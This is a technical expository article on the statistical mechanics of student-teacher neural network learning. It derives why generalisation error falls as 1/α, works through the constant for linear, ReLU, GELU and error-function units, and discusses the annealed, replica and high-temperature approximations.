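# How generalisation error falls with training set size in student-teacher learning: the 1/α law, its constant and its failures

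## What are the student, the teacher and α?

Student-teacher learning is a model of how neural networks learn from examples. One network, the teacher, has fixed weights and labels a set of inputs. A second network, the student, adjusts its own weights until its answers on those inputs come close to the teacher's. Training uses only the labelled examples, but the theorist also knows the teacher's weights, and so can compare the two networks directly and calculate the student's average error on new inputs. This is the generalisation error, ε, and a plot of ε against the number of examples is called a learning curve. The best-known result about learning curves is that ε usually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples once the student nearly matches the teacher.

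A perceptron, the simplest neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. In *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, Engel and Van den Broeck train a perceptron with 20 weights to decide which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger. A perceptron can do this perfectly if each digit has twice the weight of the digit to its right, with opposite signs for the two numbers, so a perceptron with those weights can serve as the teacher. An untrained student is right half the time. There are about a million possible inputs, but the student's error is small after a few hundred examples, because a perceptron can carry out only a limited range of rules and it doesn't take much data to pick one out. The error then falls more slowly, because the weights on the final digits matter for very few inputs and examples that pin them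 down are rare.

Physicists came to this problem in the late 1980s from the study of disordered magnets. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, traces the interest to John Hopfield, who noticed that simple neural networks resemble such magnets mathematically, and to Elizabeth Gardner, whose work opened the way to a theory of learning. In a 2019 talk, Krzakala credited the student-teacher scenario to Carnevali and Patarnello (1987), Tishby, Levin and Solla (1989), and Gardner and Derrida (1989). Most earlier calculations used random labels, which contain no rule to find. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) instead used labels from a "reference perceptron", which is the teacher.

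Computer scientists already had a theory of generalisation, but it dealt in worst-case bounds, which hold for any rule and any distribution of inputs. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues describe two findings that such bounds can miss. Networks trained on handwritten digits sometimes generalised well from fewer examples than they had weights, where the bounds guarantee nothing, and physicists had calculated learning curves with sudden drops. Neither finding contradicts a bound, since a curve can lie well below its bound and have a quite different shape. *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, also by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, explains that the bounds apply to the worst student that fits all the examples, while the physicists' calculations describe an average one.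 Calculating that average requires specifying how the inputs are distributed.

### Two networks and the angle between them

Take a network with a single hidden unit. An input ξ is a list of N numbers, each an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher has a weight vector B and the student a weight vector J, both of length √N. Each network forms a weighted sum of the input,

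$$x = \frac{J\cdot\xi}{\sqrt N}, \qquad y = \frac{B\cdot\xi}{\sqrt N},$$

and passes it through an activation function g, so that the student's output is g(x) and the teacher's is g(y). When the outputs are numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, the generalisation error is half the mean squared difference,

$$\varepsilon = \tfrac12\left\langle\,[g(x)-g(y)]^2\,\right\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over new inputs.

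It looks as though ε should depend on all 2N weights. It doesn't. Both x and y are sums of Gaussian numbers, so together they follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and means, variances and a covariance are all there is to such a distribution. The means are 0. The variances are 1, because the weight vectors have length √N. The covariance is

$$R = \frac{J\cdot B}{N},$$

the overlap, which is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. R is 1 when the student has recovered the teacher and 0 when the vectors are perpendicular. Once R is known, so is the joint distribution of x and y, and with it ε, whatever the activation function.

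For a linear unit, g(x) = x, expanding the square gives ½(1 + 1 − 2R), so ε = 1 − R. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), now standard in practice, leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, give a formula for networks of such units, which for one unit becomes

$$\varepsilon = \frac12 - \frac R4 - \frac{\sqrt{1-R^2}}{2\pi} - \frac{R\arcsin R}{2\pi}.$$

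This is about 0.34 at R = 0 and exactly 0 at R = 1.

The perceptron gives yes-or-no answers, so its generalisation error ε is instead the probability that student and teacher disagree. Each network splits the space of inputs with a flat boundary perpendicular to its weight vector, and the two disagree only about inputs that fall between the boundaries. If the angle between the weight vectors is θ, those inputs make up a fraction θ/π of the total, so ε = θ/π = arccos(R)/π (Lucibello and Malatesta, 2025, *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*). At an overlap of R = 0.9, the student is still wrong on about 14% of inputs.

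When N is large, the central limit theorem makes x and y Gaussian for most inputs with independent components of mean 0 and variance 1, so independence is a stronger assumption than Gaussianity. Real data come in clusters, which often give some indication of the boundary between classes. Biehl remarks that structureless inputs are in this sense a worst case, because only the labels carry information about the rule.

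Networks with K hidden units need more overlaps, but the error still depends only on the overlaps. Much of the theory concerns the soft committee machine, a two-layer network whose output is the sum of its hidden units' activations, with fixed output weights. With 1,000 inputs and 10 hidden units in both the student and the teacher, the student has 10,000 adjustable weights, but its error depends on 145 numbers: 100 overlaps between student and teacher units, and 45 between pairs of student units. Oostwal and colleagues reduce these to three by treating the hidden units as interchangeable.

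A teacher is realisable if the student's architecture can reproduce it exactly. A soft committee machine with 10 hidden units is realisable for a student with 10 units of the same kind but unrealisable for a student with 5, which keeps some error however much data it is trained on. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2025) uses "over-realisable" for the case where the student has more hidden units than the teacher.

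### Counting examples with α

A thousand examples are plenty for a network with 20 weights and next to nothing for one with a million. The useful measure of data is therefore a ratio. With P training examples, N inputs and K hidden units,

$$\alpha = \frac{P}{NK} = \frac{\text{number of training examples}}{\text{number of adjustable weights}}.$$

If N = 1,000 and K = 10, the student has 10,000 trainable weights, so 50,000 examples give α = 5. This count excludes the output weights, which training does not change.

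There is also a mathematical reason to use the ratio. The calculations become exact only as N goes to infinity, and if P stayed fixed, the student would learn almost nothing. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, concluded that P should generally grow in proportion to the number of adjustable weights for the error to fall by a finite amount in a large network. Theorists therefore send N and P to infinity while holding α fixed.

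Different papers define α differently. Some divide the number of examples by the input dimension alone. Others multiply by β, a number that sets how much weight training gives to fitting the examples. Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, use α for P/N and α̃ for P/(NK). Afanah and Rosenow included β in α in December 2025 but left it out three months later in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026). The table uses the example above, with β = 0.2.

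| What the paper calls α | Where | Value in the example | To get P/(NK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P/(NK) | Afanah and Rosenow, 2026 | 5 | nothing to do |
| P/N | Pérez Ortiz and colleagues | 50 | divide by K |
| βP/(NK) | Oostwal and colleagues; Afanah and Rosenow, 2025 | 1 | divide by β |
| βP/N | Biehl, for a single unit | 10 | divide by βK |

For a single unit, K is 1 and the first two rows agree. Critical values and constants from different rows are not directly comparable. The two papers by Afanah and Rosenow put the onset of specialisation, the point where each student unit settles on its own teacher unit, at about 6.28 and about 0.57 for the same kind of network. These figures don't conflict, because the first is a value of βP/(NK) when β is very small and the second is a value of P/(NK) when β is infinite. Error values also depend on the definition used. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues omit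 the factor of one half for regression, which doubles every ε.

### Training as a random draw

Real training depends on the algorithm, the starting point and when someone stops it. The theory replaces all this with a probability distribution. Add up the student's errors on all P examples to get the total training error E. Then draw a student at random, with probability

$$p(J) \propto e^{-\beta E(J)}.$$

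The result is a Gibbs student, and T = 1/β is the training temperature. At infinite temperature, E has no influence, so every student is equally likely. As T falls towards zero, only students with the lowest training error remain. If the teacher is realisable, that lowest error is zero, and the Gibbs student is a random pick from all the networks that fit every example.

Gradient descent with random noise added at every step settles into this distribution if it runs for long enough, and the strength of the noise sets the temperature. Ordinary gradient descent adds no noise and need not explore the distribution at all. But in experiments by Pérez Ortiz and colleagues, its solutions generalised as well as those from the noisy version in the limit of vanishing noise. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (Martin and Mahoney, 2017) suggests, as a qualitative analogy, that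 stopping training early acts like raising the temperature.

### Free energy, and what to average

A Gibbs student's typical overlap with the teacher depends on two opposing effects. Students close to the teacher make fewer errors, so each of them is more probable, but there are far fewer of them.

The volume of weight space falls steeply as a student's overlap R with the teacher grows. For one hidden unit, it shrinks roughly as (1 − R²)^(N/2). With N = 1,000, the students at R = 0.5 fill about 10⁻⁶² of the volume that those at R = 0 fill, so without data a random student is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the teacher. Training examples favour students closer to the teacher. A perceptron student errs on half the inputs at R = 0 and on a third at R = 0.5. With enough examples that each student's training error per example matches its generalisation error, the student at R = 0.5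 becomes more probable relative to the one at R = 0 by a factor of e^(βP/6). This factor offsets the difference in volume when βP reaches about 860, which takes about 86,000 examples at a temperature of 100.

The free energy does this bookkeeping for every R at once. Per weight, and multiplied by β, it is

$$\beta f(R) = \alpha\beta\,\varepsilon(R) - \tfrac12\ln(1-R^2)$$

for one hidden unit at high temperature. The first term is the training error, and the second, which comes from the logarithm of the volume (the entropy), grows as the volume shrinks. Typical students have the R that makes the sum smallest. Students elsewhere are exponentially rarer as N grows, so in a large network a single value of R describes practically all of them.

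That formula rests on the assumption that training error and generalisation error match. In general they don't, because the student has fitted itself to one particular training set, and the set is random. The total weight of all students,

$$Z = \int e^{-\beta E(J)}\,dJ,$$

with the integral over weight vectors of length √N, changes from one training set to the next. To describe a typical training set, one has to take the logarithm of Z first and average over training sets afterwards. Physicists call this the quenched average, ⟨ln Z⟩, and it is hard to calculate.

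The annealed approximation instead averages Z over training sets first and then takes the logarithm. This is much easier, but a few unusual training sets with a very large Z can dominate the average. The same thing happens with any long product of random numbers, which Lucibello and Malatesta set as an exercise. If you multiply 50 numbers picked uniformly between 1 and 2, the average product is about 2.6 times the typical one. With 1,000 numbers, it is about 200 million times as large. Z behaves in much the same way because it contains one factor for each example.

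The problem disappears in the high-temperature limit, where β goes to zero and P goes to infinity with βP/(NK) fixed. Each example then has almost no effect on the student, but there are so many that they cover the input space thoroughly. Training and generalisation error therefore coincide, E becomes Pε for every training set, and the order of averaging no longer matters. But the effects of temperature and the amount of data can no longer be separated, because the results depend on them only through βP/(NK). This is why so many definitions of α include β.

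The replica method goes after the quenched average itself, through the identity

$$\langle \ln Z\rangle = \lim_{n\to0}\frac{\langle Z^n\rangle-1}{n}.$$

For a whole number n, Zⁿ describes n copies (replicas) of the student, all trained on the same examples, and its average over training sets is manageable. The calculation must track the overlaps between copies as well as those with the teacher. The last step treats n as a continuous variable and lets it shrink to zero. Haussler and colleagues wanted rigorous bounds, so they avoided the method because it exchanges two limits without proof. Mathematicians have since confirmed some of its predictions, including, as Pérez Ortiz and colleagues note, results for committee machines with smooth, bounded activation functions.

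The accuracy of the high-temperature limit and the annealed approximation depends mostly on the teacher. Seung and colleagues compared both with the replica calculation for perceptrons. Both predicted the generalisation error very well when the teacher was realisable, but in general gave the wrong shape for the learning curve when it was unrealisable.

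## Why does the error fall as 1/α near the teacher?

In the high-temperature limit, the typical student minimises the sum of a training-error term and an entropy term. When there is plenty of data, that student is close to the teacher, where both terms take a simple form and most details of the network no longer matter.

### From volume to error

Let D = NK be the number of adjustable weights, and let δ be the distance between the student's weights and the teacher's, taken over all D weights at once. The error is zero at δ = 0. Suppose that it grows nearby as the a-th power of the distance,

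$$\varepsilon = c\,\delta^{a},$$

where c and a depend on the network. For a single linear unit, ε = 1 − R is the squared distance divided by 2N, so a = 2. Smooth errors in general have this exponent. The error is never negative, so it has a minimum at the teacher and no slope there, and the first term in its expansion is quadratic (unless the curvature happens to vanish too). A perceptron has a = 1, because its error is proportional to the angle between the two weight vectors.

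The students with error below ε fill a ball around the teacher with radius (ε/c)^(1/a). In D dimensions the volume of a ball is proportional to the D-th power of its radius, so

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{c}\right)^{D/a}.$$

With 10,000 weights and a = 2, halving the error shrinks this volume by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰⁵.

The entropy per weight is ln V divided by D. The free energy per weight, multiplied by β as before, is therefore

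$$\beta f(\varepsilon) = \alpha\beta\,\varepsilon - \frac1a\ln\varepsilon + \text{constant}.$$

Its derivative, αβ − 1/(aε), is zero at

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{a\,\alpha\beta} = \frac{T}{a\,\alpha}.$$

This is the 1/α law. The power of α comes from the logarithm in the entropy. Halving the error lowers the entropy per weight by (ln 2)/a, however small the error is. It also lowers the training-error term by αβε/2, which shrinks in proportion to ε. Doubling the amount of data therefore halves the error at which the two reductions balance.

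For a single linear unit, the full free energy is αβ(1 − R) − ½ ln(1 − R²). At αβ = 10, its exact minimum has an error of 0.0488, while the approximate law gives 0.05.

The minimum of the free energy is the most probable error, but near the teacher we can also calculate the average. The probability of finding a student with error ε is proportional to ε^(D/a − 1) e^(−βPε), which is a gamma distribution. Its mean is exactly 1/(aαβ) for any number of weights, and its relative spread is √(a/D), or 1.4% for 10,000 weights and a = 2.

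The result doesn't depend on the constant c, which adds the same amount, −(1/a) ln c, to the entropy at every ε and so doesn't move the minimum. If c doubles, a student at a given distance from the teacher makes twice the error, but the typical student moves closer by a factor of 2^(1/a), so its error stays the same. The result also holds if some directions in weight space affect the output more than others, because the ball becomes an ellipsoid whose volume depends on ε in the same way.

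Afanah and Rosenow carried out the minimisation for soft committee machines of ReLU units, and their solution shows this compensation. With one hidden unit, 1 − R settles at 1/(αβ). With many hidden units its average is 2/(αβ), so each student unit is less well aligned with its teacher unit. But the deviations of different units partly cancel in the summed output, so the generalisation error is 1/(2αβ) in both cases.

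Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung stated the result in 1990, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, for any training error that is a smooth function of continuous weights. The perceptron's error is not smooth, but a version of the same argument, given by Martin and Mahoney, applies to it even at zero temperature. A student with error ε agrees with the teacher on one random example with probability 1 − ε, and on P independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^P, which is close to e^(−Pε) when ε is small. Among students that agree with the teacher on all P examples, the average volume with error near ε is then largest where ln ε − αε is largest, at ε = 1/α. This calculation uses the annealed approximation, and the exact calculation gives a smaller constant but the same power of α.

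A perceptron's error is therefore still proportional to 1/α at T = 0, because yes-or-no labels never determine the boundary exactly. In smooth regression without label noise, the law's error term, T/(2α), comes entirely from randomness in training and goes to zero with T.

### Equipartition

The total training error makes the law easier to remember. When training and generalisation error coincide, it is

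$$E = P\varepsilon = \frac{P\,T}{a\,\alpha} = \frac{D\,T}{a}.$$

For a = 2, each weight contributes T/2 to the total, whatever the size of the training set. Dividing the total, D·T/2, by the number of examples P gives T/(2α) per example.

In physics this rule is the equipartition theorem. A mass on a spring in contact with surroundings at temperature T has an average elastic energy of T/2 (with Boltzmann's constant set to 1), whether the spring is stiff or soft. A stiff spring stores more energy for a given displacement, but it moves less. Similarly, a weight with a strong effect on the output fluctuates less than one with a weak effect, and the two contribute equally to the training error. If the exponent a differs between weights, each weight contributes T/a. The error still falls as 1/α, and its constant is the average of 1/a over the weights.

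Something like equipartition also appears when language models are trained. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss as a river valley, with steep walls in some directions and a nearly flat floor in the others. Random errors in the gradient keep the weights bouncing between the walls. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η and gradient noise of standard deviation σ_g, each steep direction adds ησ_g²/4 to the average loss. This amount does not depend on how steep the direction is, and the learning rate plays the role of temperature.

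To test this, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and varied the learning rate at the end of training. The final loss rose linearly with this rate, except at very low rates, where the learning rate had fallen too fast for the model to stay in equilibrium. From the slope, they estimated that there were about 5 million steep directions, or 4% of the number of parameters. The estimate is rough because it assumes equal gradient noise in every steep direction and treats Adam, the optimiser they used, as a simpler one without momentum.

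The training set stayed the same size throughout the experiment, so the results bear on equipartition but not on the 1/α law itself. They do raise the question of what D should count. A direction that leaves the error unchanged contributes nothing to E, so D ought to count only the directions that change the error. In a network like GPT-2 small, that number could be far below the number of weights.

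### A student that can be solved exactly

The derivation assumed that training error and generalisation error coincide. For a linear student, there is no need to assume it.

Take a student with output J·ξ/√N and let its weight vector have any length, with every vector equally likely before training (a flat prior). A linear teacher B supplies labels without noise. The total training error is

$$E = \frac12\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\left[\frac{(J-B)\cdot\xi^\mu}{\sqrt N}\right]^2,$$

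where ξ^μ is the μ-th training input. This is quadratic in J − B, so for any given training set the Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian centred on the teacher. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the training inputs vary a lot and wide where they vary little. Averaging over Gaussian training inputs gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac T2\cdot\frac{N}{P-N-1}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{T}{2(\alpha-1)} \qquad (\alpha>1)$$

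as N becomes large. With fewer examples than weights, some directions are perpendicular to every training input. Nothing stops the student from drifting along them, and the error is infinite.

Equipartition holds for every training set that covers all N directions, so the total training error averages exactly NT/2, or T/(2α) per example. The 1/α law is therefore exact for this student's training error at any α above 1, and the generalisation error is larger by a factor of α/(α − 1).

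That factor comes from uneven coverage. New inputs have variance 1 in every direction, but a finite training set has more variance in some directions than in others. By a standard result on random matrices, these variances lie between (1 − 1/√α)² and (1 + 1/√α)². At α = 2 the lowest is about 0.09. In that direction the student can differ greatly from the teacher with little effect on the training error, and the same difference causes about 12 times as much error on new inputs as on the training inputs. More data makes the coverage more even, as the table shows for T = 1.

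| α | Variance of training inputs, lowest to highest direction | Training error per example, which is also the 1/α law | Generalisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 0.05 | 0.0556 |
| 100 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.005 | 0.00505 |

The 1/α law underestimates the error by 50% at α = 2, 10% at α = 10 and 1% at α = 100. The discrepancy vanishes in the high-temperature limit, where α goes to infinity with αβ held fixed, because the 1 in α − 1 becomes negligible.

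Few people train linear models at a positive temperature, but ordinary least squares leads to the same formula. Suppose that the teacher's labels carry random noise of variance σ², and that the student is the weight vector with the lowest training error. The noise pushes this student away from the teacher, and it does so most in the directions that the training inputs cover badly. Those are also the directions in which a Gibbs student wanders most. Measured against the teacher's noise-free output, the error is

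$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sigma^2}{2(\alpha-1)},$$

with σ² in place of T. A student with 1,000 weights and 11,000 examples whose labels have noise of standard deviation 0.1 ends up with an error of 0.0005. If training is random and the labels are noisy too, the two effects add, and T + σ² replaces σ².

### How far the approximations carry

For the linear student, the annealed approximation gives the exact generalisation error at every temperature, including the correction that the high-temperature limit misses. The approximation replaces αβε in the free energy with (α/2) ln(1 + 2βε) and leaves the entropy term as −½ ln ε, so the minimum is at ε = T/(2(α − 1)).

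With label noise, the annealed average still gives the right generalisation error but the wrong training error. At zero temperature it gives a training error of zero, but least squares leaves an error of ½σ²(1 − 1/α) per example, because a linear function with N weights can't fit P noisy labels exactly when P is larger than N. The annealed average is wrong about the training error because rare training sets with almost no noise dominate it.

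Most students have no exact solution this simple, so it matters how accurate the approximations are for them. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1991), in *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, compared the approximations with Monte Carlo simulations, which draw students at random from the Gibbs distribution. They used perceptrons with discrete weights, whose learning curves drop suddenly. The approximations were quantitatively accurate at high temperature but only qualitatively correct at low temperature.

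In the 1992 paper that made the comparison with the replica method, Seung and colleagues also showed that smooth networks (those with continuous weights and smooth activation functions) follow an inverse power law once there is enough data. They then proposed a classification of the forms that learning curves can take at large α for realisable teachers in general. This classification relies on the assumption that approximations tested on single-layer perceptrons also hold for multilayer networks.

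The high-temperature free energy shows why the error can fall in only a few ways. If s(ε) is the entropy per weight of students with error ε, the typical student has the error at which the slope of s equals αβ. The error at large α therefore depends on how this slope behaves as ε approaches zero. With continuous weights, the slope grows as 1/(aε) and the error falls as 1/α. If the slope grows only logarithmically, the error falls exponentially. If the slope has an upper limit, then once there is enough data for αβ to exceed it, no positive error satisfies the condition and the error jumps to zero. Discrete weights can produce either the exponential fall or the jump.

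Haussler and colleagues turned this competition between entropy and error into a theorem. They group the students by generalisation error, multiply the number in each group by the probability (1 − ε)^P that a given member fits all the examples, and add the products for the groups above some chosen error. If the sum is small, then with high probability every student that fits the examples has an error below the chosen one. This upper bound holds for any training method that fits all the data. But the theorem applies only to a finite number of possible students. With continuous weights the sum diverges, so the theorem does not directly prove the 1/α law.

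The approximations often fail for unrealisable teachers. T/(aα) always rises with the temperature T, but Seung and colleagues found that for these teachers, raising the temperature, which makes training more random, sometimes lowers the generalisation error.

### What the derivation assumes

The step from volume to error relies on five assumptions, and some of them matter more than others.

- The teacher is an isolated point in weight space. Exact copies of it are harmless. A soft committee machine with 10 hidden units has 10!, or about 3.6 million, equally good arrangements of its units, but each is a separate point, and multiplying the volume by a constant doesn't move the minimum. A continuous family of perfect students is another matter. If the 10 units were linear, only the sum of their weight vectors would affect the output. Nine tenths of the directions would be flat, and the error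 would be a tenth of 1/(2αβ).

- The weights are continuous. If each weight can only be +1 or −1, there are no students arbitrarily close to the teacher, and the formula for the volume fails.

- The error grows as a power of the distance. It is possible to invent exceptions, such as an error of e^(−1/δ), which is flatter near the teacher than any power. The typical error is then roughly 1/(αβ ln αβ), which falls slightly faster than 1/α. Ordinary activation functions don't behave like this.

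- The examples are independent. Suppose that a training set of P examples really consists of P/2 examples, each included twice. For the linear student without label noise, the error becomes T/(2(α − 2)), which hardly differs from the original at large α, because repeating an example is equivalent to halving the temperature. For least squares with noisy labels, repetition does real damage. The copies carry the same noise as the originals, so the error is σ²/(α − 2), about twice what P independent examples would give.

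- The student is already close to the teacher. The derivation finds a minimum of the free energy near the teacher, but it can't tell whether there is a better one elsewhere, or whether training will get there. In wide soft committee machines with ReLU units, Afanah and Rosenow found that the error stays near 0.09 until the hidden units specialise. At αβ = 1, well before specialisation, the formula 1/(2αβ) gives 0.5, more than five times the actual error. Away from the teacher, then, the law can overestimate the error as well as underestimate it.

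## How does the constant depend on the activation function?

The constant is the same for most activation functions. Near the teacher, the activation function affects the error only through the coefficient c in ε = cδᵃ, and c drops out of the minimisation. Explicit calculations for soft committee machines confirm this, giving an error of 1/(2αβ) at large α for both smooth S-shaped units and ReLU. The activation function does determine how closely the student recovers the teacher's weights, and the differences are large in wide networks. A few activation functions do change the constant.

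### Error-function and ReLU units

The early calculations used the activation function g(x) = erf(x/√2), a smooth step from −1 to 1. It looks much like the hyperbolic tangent that practitioners used at the time, but its Gaussian averages have simple formulas.

Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998), in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, solved this network in the high-temperature limit. For a large number of hidden units, they found that a specialised student's overlap with its teacher satisfies

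$$\alpha\beta = \frac{\pi R\sqrt{4-R^2}}{(1-R^2)\left(2-\sqrt{4-R^2}\right)}.$$

Near R = 1 this becomes 1 − R ≈ 10.15/(αβ), and their formula for the error then gives ε = 1/(2αβ). The text of their preprint gives a value of ε four times as large, but this looks like a slip because it contradicts their equations. For a single hidden unit, Oostwal and colleagues later obtained 1/(2αβ) with both error function and ReLU activations.

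The high-temperature limit can't show whether the constant survives at ordinary temperatures. Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik (1999), in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, used the replica method to treat any temperature, again for many hidden units. They report only that the error decays like 1/(αβ), but the constant follows from their free energy. Let q be the overlap between matching units of two students drawn independently after training on the same examples. Let η be the error of one of these students measured against the other instead of against the teacher. Close to the teacher, the free energy becomes

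$$\frac{2\beta F}{NK} = \alpha\left[\frac{\beta(2\varepsilon-\eta)}{1+\beta\eta} + \ln(1+\beta\eta)\right] - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\eta} - \ln\eta + \text{constant}.$$

The activation function now appears only in the constant. Setting the derivatives with respect to ε and η to zero gives η = 2ε and

$$\varepsilon = \frac{T}{2(\alpha-1)},$$

which is the exact result for a linear student with one hidden unit. At large α it becomes 1/(2αβ). The relation η = 2ε has a simple geometric reason. The two students deviate from the teacher independently, so the squared distance between them is twice the squared distance from either one to the teacher.

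Afanah and Rosenow repeated the replica calculation for ReLU in March 2026. Their free energy has the same structure but different functions of the overlaps. At large α they found 1 − R = 2/(αβ), 1 − q = 4/(αβ) and ε = 1/(2αβ). They concluded that the activation function affects the onset of specialisation but not the leading behaviour at large α.

In an annealed calculation of December 2025, Afanah and Rosenow found a cancellation between hidden units that halves the error in a wide network. Misalignment between each student unit and its matching teacher unit would alone produce an error of 1/(αβ). The overlaps of student units with the wrong teacher units and with each other together subtract 1/(2αβ).

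Simulations support these calculations, though none isolates the constant. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues trained students with 500 inputs and 10 hidden units by noisy gradient descent at β = 10, and their results agreed well with the replica curves for both activation functions. In the specialised phase, this agreement depended partly on starting the student close to the teacher, because runs from random weights could get stuck in an unspecialised state.

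Ahr and colleagues tested ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which has no known temperature, so they plotted generalisation error against training error to eliminate β. Near the teacher, their free energy gives a ratio of generalisation error to training error of α/(α − 1) for any activation function, the same as for the linear student. Their simulations used α = 5, where this ratio is 1.25. For small enough learning rates, the simulated pairs of errors lay close to the predicted curve. This supports the theory's account of which students training finds, but it can't confirm the value 1/(2αβ) without a temperature.

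### How closely the student recovers the weights

The overlaps do depend on the activation function. The papers give them case by case, but a general formula follows from equipartition.

Start with one hidden unit. When R is close to 1, the student's weighted sum x differs from the teacher's sum y by a small amount u, and the outputs differ by about g′(y)u, where g′ is the slope of the activation function. The mean square of u is 2(1 − R). In a large network u is practically independent of y, so

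$$\varepsilon \approx \langle g'^2\rangle\,(1-R),$$

where ⟨g′²⟩ is the mean squared slope for a Gaussian input of variance 1. Setting this equal to 1/(2αβ) gives

$$1-R = \frac{1}{2\alpha\beta\,\langle g'^2\rangle}.$$

A ReLU has slope 0 for half the inputs and slope 1 for the other half, so ⟨g′²⟩ = ½ and 1 − R = 1/(αβ), as Afanah and Rosenow found in 2025. For the error function, ⟨g′²⟩ = 2/(π√3) ≈ 0.37, so 1 − R ≈ 1.36/(αβ). Oostwal and colleagues leave the constant 1.36 unspecified, but expanding their equation for R gives the same value.

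The kink in the ReLU does not change the leading term in ε. The student and teacher pre-activations have opposite signs on a fraction of inputs proportional to √(1 − R), and on those inputs both outputs are close to zero. The resulting correction to ε is of order (1 − R)^(3/2), which vanishes faster than the leading term as R → 1.

With K hidden units, the outputs differ by the sum of g′(yᵢ)uᵢ over the units, divided by √K. Squaring this sum produces terms for pairs of different units as well as for each unit separately. The slopes of different units are independent, so a pair contributes ⟨g′⟩², while a single unit contributes ⟨g′²⟩. Collecting the terms gives

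$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{2K}\left[\operatorname{Var}g'\sum_i\langle u_i^2\rangle + \langle g'\rangle^2\Big\langle\Big(\sum_i u_i\Big)^2\Big\rangle\right],$$

where Var g′ = ⟨g′²⟩ − ⟨g′⟩² is the variance of the slope.

The second term depends only on the sum of the deviations. Each input has K weights, one leading to each hidden unit. If they all change by the same amount, the sum changes, and both terms in the formula resist. But there are K − 1 other directions in which the changes add up to zero, and there only the variance of the slope resists. Equipartition assigns the same total error, T/2, to every direction, so the student wanders much further in the directions with little resistance. Averaging over all K directions gives

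$$1-R = \frac{1}{2\alpha\beta}\left[\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}g'} + \frac1K\,\frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}g'+K\langle g'\rangle^2}\right].$$

For K = 1 this is the single-unit formula. For large K it becomes

$$1-R = \frac{1}{2\alpha\beta\,\operatorname{Var}g'}.$$

For ReLU, the variance of the slope is ¼, so 1 − R = 2/(αβ), which agrees with both of Afanah and Rosenow's calculations for many units. At intermediate K, the general formula simplifies to 1 − R = 2K/[(K + 1)αβ], which is within 10% of the many-unit limit at K = 10. For the error function, the variance is only 2/(π√3) − 1/π ≈ 0.049, so 1 − R = 10.15/(αβ), which also follows from the equation of Biehl and colleagues.

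The table also includes GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Richert, Straat and colleagues studied it at high temperature in *Layered Neural Networks with GELU Activation, a Statistical Mechanics Analysis* (2023). GELU multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than γx, where γ is a slope parameter, here set to 1. The GELU values come from the formulas above.

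| Activation function | ⟨g′²⟩ | Var g′ | αβ(1 − R), one hidden unit | αβ(1 − R), many hidden units | αβε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.5 |
| GELU, γ = 1 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 1.10 | 2.43 | 0.5 |
| Error function | 0.37 | 0.049 | 1.36 | 10.15 | 0.5 |

The variance of the slope matters because it makes it possible to distinguish hidden units using the data. If every unit had the same constant slope, a student could add a vector to one unit's weights and subtract it from another's without changing the output. When slopes vary across inputs, this exchange changes the output on inputs where the two units have different slopes. There are many such inputs for ReLU units, whose slope is either 0 or 1, whereas the slope of an error-function unit varies much less around its mean.

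For a wide network at αβ = 100 in the high-temperature limit, 1/(2αβ) is 0.0050, and solving the full equations gives generalisation errors of 0.0052 for ReLU and 0.0056 for the error function. The overlaps are 0.977 and 0.867, so a typical ReLU unit is 12° from its teacher unit and a typical error-function unit is 30° away. The two students generalise almost equally well, although the error-function student's weights are much further from the teacher's.

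Its large deviations add so little error because most of them cancel in the summed output. The fraction of the error that cancels is ⟨g′⟩²/⟨g′²⟩, which is 50% for ReLU and 87% for the error function.

Splitting the activation function into Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another for Gaussian inputs, gives another way to see the difference. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues mention that Citton, Richert and Biehl (2025) used such an expansion to treat a wide class of activation functions in the limit of very large data sets. If the k-th normalised polynomial has coefficient cₖ, then

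$$\langle g'^2\rangle = \sum_{k\ge1}k\,c_k^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}g' = \sum_{k\ge2}k\,c_k^2.$$

The linear part, k = 1, helps determine the weights of a single unit but can't distinguish one unit from another in a wide network. It accounts for 95% of the output variance for an error-function unit and 73% for a ReLU.

The same reasoning covers hidden units with unequal output weights, provided that the student knows these weights. If unit i's contribution to the output has an extra factor vᵢ, then in a wide network

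$$1-R_i = \frac{1}{2\alpha\beta\,v_i^2\operatorname{Var}g'}.$$

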